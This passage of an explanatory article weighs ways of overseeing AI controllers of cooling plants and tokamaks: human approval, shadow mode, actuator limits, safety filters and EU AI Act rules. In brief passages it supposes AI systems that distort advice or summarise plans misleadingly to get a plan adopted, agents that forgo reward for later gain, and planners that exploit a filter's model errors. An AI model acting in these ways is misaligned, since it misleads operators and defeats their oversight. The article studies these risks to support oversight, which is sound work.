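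In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with the building-equipment company Trane to adapt the method to two sites. One was a university campus, and the other combined shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The networks forecast energy use over a fixed period, and a search compared about 100,000 possible actions at each step. In some conditions, the controller ran the cooling towers harder to make colder water, which saved more energy in the chillers than the extra energy the towers used.

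*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, trained entirely on past records. The method controlled air-cooling units in a commercial data centre in China for 2,000 hours without breaking a safety limit.

| System | Who or what acted | Reported improvement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | Managers following recommendations | 40% | The same site without recommendations |
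| Google, 2018 | Software | 12% at launch, about 30% nine months later | Efficiency before AI control |
| Trane sites | Software | 9% and 13% | Hand-written rules, on alternate days |
| Commercial data centre in China | Software | 14–21% | Conventional controllers at similar server loads |

These figures don't show that systems that act save more energy than systems that advise. The highest figure comes from the advisory system, and the systems measured and controlled different things. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published savings are not always comparable and may be of little use to operators estimating what they could save. The advisory system's operators wanted automatic control because following its advice was laborious. That supports Gwern's economic argument, but it isn't evidence that acting systems get better results.

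### Human approval

As a middle option between advice and automatic control, software can prepare each command and wait for a person to approve it. This works if the person has time to judge the command and knows enough to refuse a bad one.

A five-minute cycle produces 288 decisions a day. If each took two minutes to check, one site would need 9.6 hours of checking a day, which is possible but expensive. In a tokamak, some corrections must happen within milliseconds, so nobody could approve them one by one. People can still approve a controller's limits in advance, or a complete plan, such as the ramp-down schedules that researchers programmed into TCV between shots.

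Operators can also review only the difficult cases. In the design that Lu and Bengio describe, software outside the predictor proposes actions, and the predictor estimates their likely benefits and harms. Explicit rules then determine whether an action can go ahead, needs a person's approval or should be replaced by a safer alternative. If one cooling decision in a hundred needed approval, an operator would see about three a day. But the operator would never see a harmful action that the predictor wrongly rated as safe.

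Even with plenty of time, operators may not know enough to judge a command. Gamble and Gao report that the automatic system found ways of cooling that surprised the operators, such as using winter conditions to make unusually cold water. Refusing every unfamiliar command would lose such savings, but an operator who had seen many of them work might approve a bad one. Gwern adds that people who mostly follow a machine's suggestions lose the skill to correct them, and cites Stuart Armstrong's warning that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out its main drawback.

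Operators can partly evaluate a controller before they let it operate actuators. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a simulator for liquid-cooled data centres, proposes starting in "shadow mode". The controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but engineers only log the commands and compare them with what the existing system does, without carrying them out. The controller would then run a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision.

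Like a test on recorded demonstrations, shadow mode seldom reveals what the new controller would do in states that the existing one avoids.

### When software carries out the answers

People who discuss AI safety online disagree about whether an oracle becomes an agent once somebody carries out its answers directly. For example, someone might ask an oracle which code to put into a robot and install whatever it returns. One side argues that the oracle and the robot together act on the world, so calling the oracle a mere adviser makes no difference. Gwern makes a similar point about Google Maps, whose directions change the traffic because so many drivers follow them.

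The other side argues that an agent differs from an oracle in how it selects its outputs. An agent selects them for their effects, whereas an oracle selects them by a standard such as truth. Except when a forecast influences what it predicts, that standard does not depend on how people respond to the answer.

Kenton and colleagues' test fits this second view. The test is to change the effects of a system's outputs and see whether the outputs change too. The tearing-mode network on DIII-D would give the same probabilities even if a physicist reversed the rule that acts on them. The network and the rule steer the plasma together, as the first side says, but the rule alone sets the direction.

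The test is harder to apply when someone asks for an action. A person who asks how warm the server room will be at noon wants a forecast, but one who asks which settings will use the least energy wants an action selected for its effects. Software that carries out that action is what Karnofsky called an agent. Google's system was already choosing actions for their predicted effect on energy use when it made recommendations in 2016, before the 2018 change removed the managers' decision.

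An honest answer to such a question still serves only the goal stated in the question. An agent that wanted to save energy might distort its other answers to get people to adopt its plan, but the oracle has no reason to do so. One defender of the second view grants that connecting an oracle to the world through a feedback loop could produce dangerous agency, but is much less worried about a plan that somebody requested. A critic finds this plausible but not certain.

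The defence also requires consequence-invariant training, so engineers must not simply keep whichever version gives the advice that works out best.

### Fewer actuators, shorter horizons and frozen policies

Engineers who close the loop can limit what the controller can do. The most direct way is to give it fewer actuators or a narrower range for each, as PACMAN does with its fixed limits on commands. Lazic and colleagues also limited how far each fan and valve could move in one 30-second step. These limits don't rely on a forecast, so they hold even if the controller's model or reward is wrong. But a controller can still do damage within them, for instance by setting every fan to the lowest permitted speed on a hot day.

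These limits also reduce performance, so there is always a reason to relax them. The operator of the data centre in China first let Zhan and colleagues control 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room, then 6, then all 11. Efficiency tended to improve as they controlled more units. Gamble and Gao likewise expected to widen their system's operating range as the technology matured.

A short horizon removes the benefit of slow plans, but it can also make a controller worse at its job. This may have happened when a reward-trained policy on the DIII-D tokamak lost its plasma. A short horizon also doesn't fully protect against such plans, since some of Krueger and colleagues' agents gave up immediate reward for a later gain even with a horizon of one step.

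Freezing a policy ensures that engineers run the version they tested, but it doesn't remove any tricks the policy has already learned. It also prevents useful adaptation. In the Trane experiments, dirt and mineral deposits gradually made equipment less efficient, and sensor readings drifted, then jumped when the sensors were recalibrated. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues therefore retrained their networks every day on the results of the controller's own commands. Engineers could instead freeze each new version and test it before it replaces the last one, but the controller would then lag behind changes in the plant.

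### Safety filters

A safety filter checks commands before they reach the actuators. *Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (2022) defines it as a filter that changes a learned controller's unsafe commands only as much as needed to keep the system within a safe set of states.

Suppose the deviation in the one-line system must not exceed 4 and there are no disturbances. At a deviation of 3.8, a proposed command of 0 would lead to 1.2 × 3.8 = 4.56. The filter substitutes −0.56, the smallest change that brings the next deviation down to 4. The best controller would have proposed −3.0, which the filter would have passed unchanged. If a bad controller keeps proposing 0, the filter sends −0.8 at every later step, which holds the deviation at 4. So the filter enforces the limit but does not bring the system back to its target.

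Because of disturbances, aiming for exactly 4 would break the limit half the time. A filter that aimed for 2 would send −2.56 instead. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the next deviation would exceed 4 only about 2 per cent of the time.

Checking one step ahead may not be enough. Suppose the maximum deviation is 6 and commands must lie between −1 and 1. At a deviation of 5, a command of 0 leads to 6, which is within the limit, but from there even the strongest opposing command leads to 6.2. The filter in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) prevents this by planning several steps ahead. The plan must respect every limit and end in a set of states that a known safe rule can handle from then on. In this example, that set is deviations up to 5, so at 5 the filter would allow only −1.

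All of this depends on the filter's model. If the maximum is again 4 but the model has a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 1.2, the filter forecasts that a command of 0 will leave a deviation of 3.8 unchanged. It lets the command through, and the deviation rises to 4.56. The filter then starts to intervene, but too weakly. If the controller keeps proposing 0, the deviation settles at 5, even though the filter now changes the command at every step.

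If the coils are connected backwards, the filter makes the deviation worse. Its −0.56 pushes the deviation to 5.12, further than if it had let the 0 through, and its next correction pushes it to 8.3.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model's assumptions can make a predictive filter fail. After an unexpected push, for example, no plan may meet all the limits, so the filter has no valid command to issue. They add a second calculation, which always has a solution because it penalizes violations of the limits instead of forbidding them. It steers the system back to states where the original filter works. This helps the system recover from a disturbance, but the second calculation also relies on a model and would not correct a reversed sign.

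A filter that uses the same model as the controller has the same errors, and a planner's search tends to find those errors. In the Trane experiments, one set of networks forecast both the energy use and whether an action would break a limit. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues trained several copies and added a safety margin where their forecasts disagreed. The margin helps only if the copies do not all make the same mistake. The second check at Google's sites is more independent because the local control system uses its own limits.

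People also have to specify the limits. The Trane controller had 59 limits on its commands, which it could always satisfy, and 24 on the resulting measurements, which it could satisfy only to the extent that its forecasts were accurate. Building managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they struggled to list all such situations beforehand. Some combinations of limits ruled out every action. Writing limits for a household robot would be far harder, because a filter on its movements would not restrict what it says to its owners.

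Filters can still work much better than putting safety into the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a cooling controller that first learned by imitation. A filter then corrected its unsafe commands before they took effect. The controller broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties, while still saving substantial power. According to the review, evidence from working data centres has not kept up with the algorithms' growing sophistication.

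### Safety components in EU law

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI largely by how it is used, so a system is not exempt just because it only makes predictions. One of the Act's categories is the safety component, roughly a part that performs a safety function or whose failure could endanger people or property. A network that only forecasts dangerous faults could qualify if a machine's protection depended on its warnings.

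Safety components can count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings extra duties for the companies that make and use them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed when these duties start, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) lists the new dates. For a list of sensitive uses that includes some in critical infrastructure, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, they apply from 2 August 2028.

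The amendment also narrows the definition. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, features that only assist users or optimise performance will not automatically count as high-risk if their failure creates no danger. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* gives 2 August 2028 as the starting date. Software that reduces a boiler's gas consumption might fall outside the high-risk rules, while software that shuts off the gas when it forecasts a fault probably would not. Machinery with AI components will only have to meet the safety rules for machinery, which must give the same level of protection.
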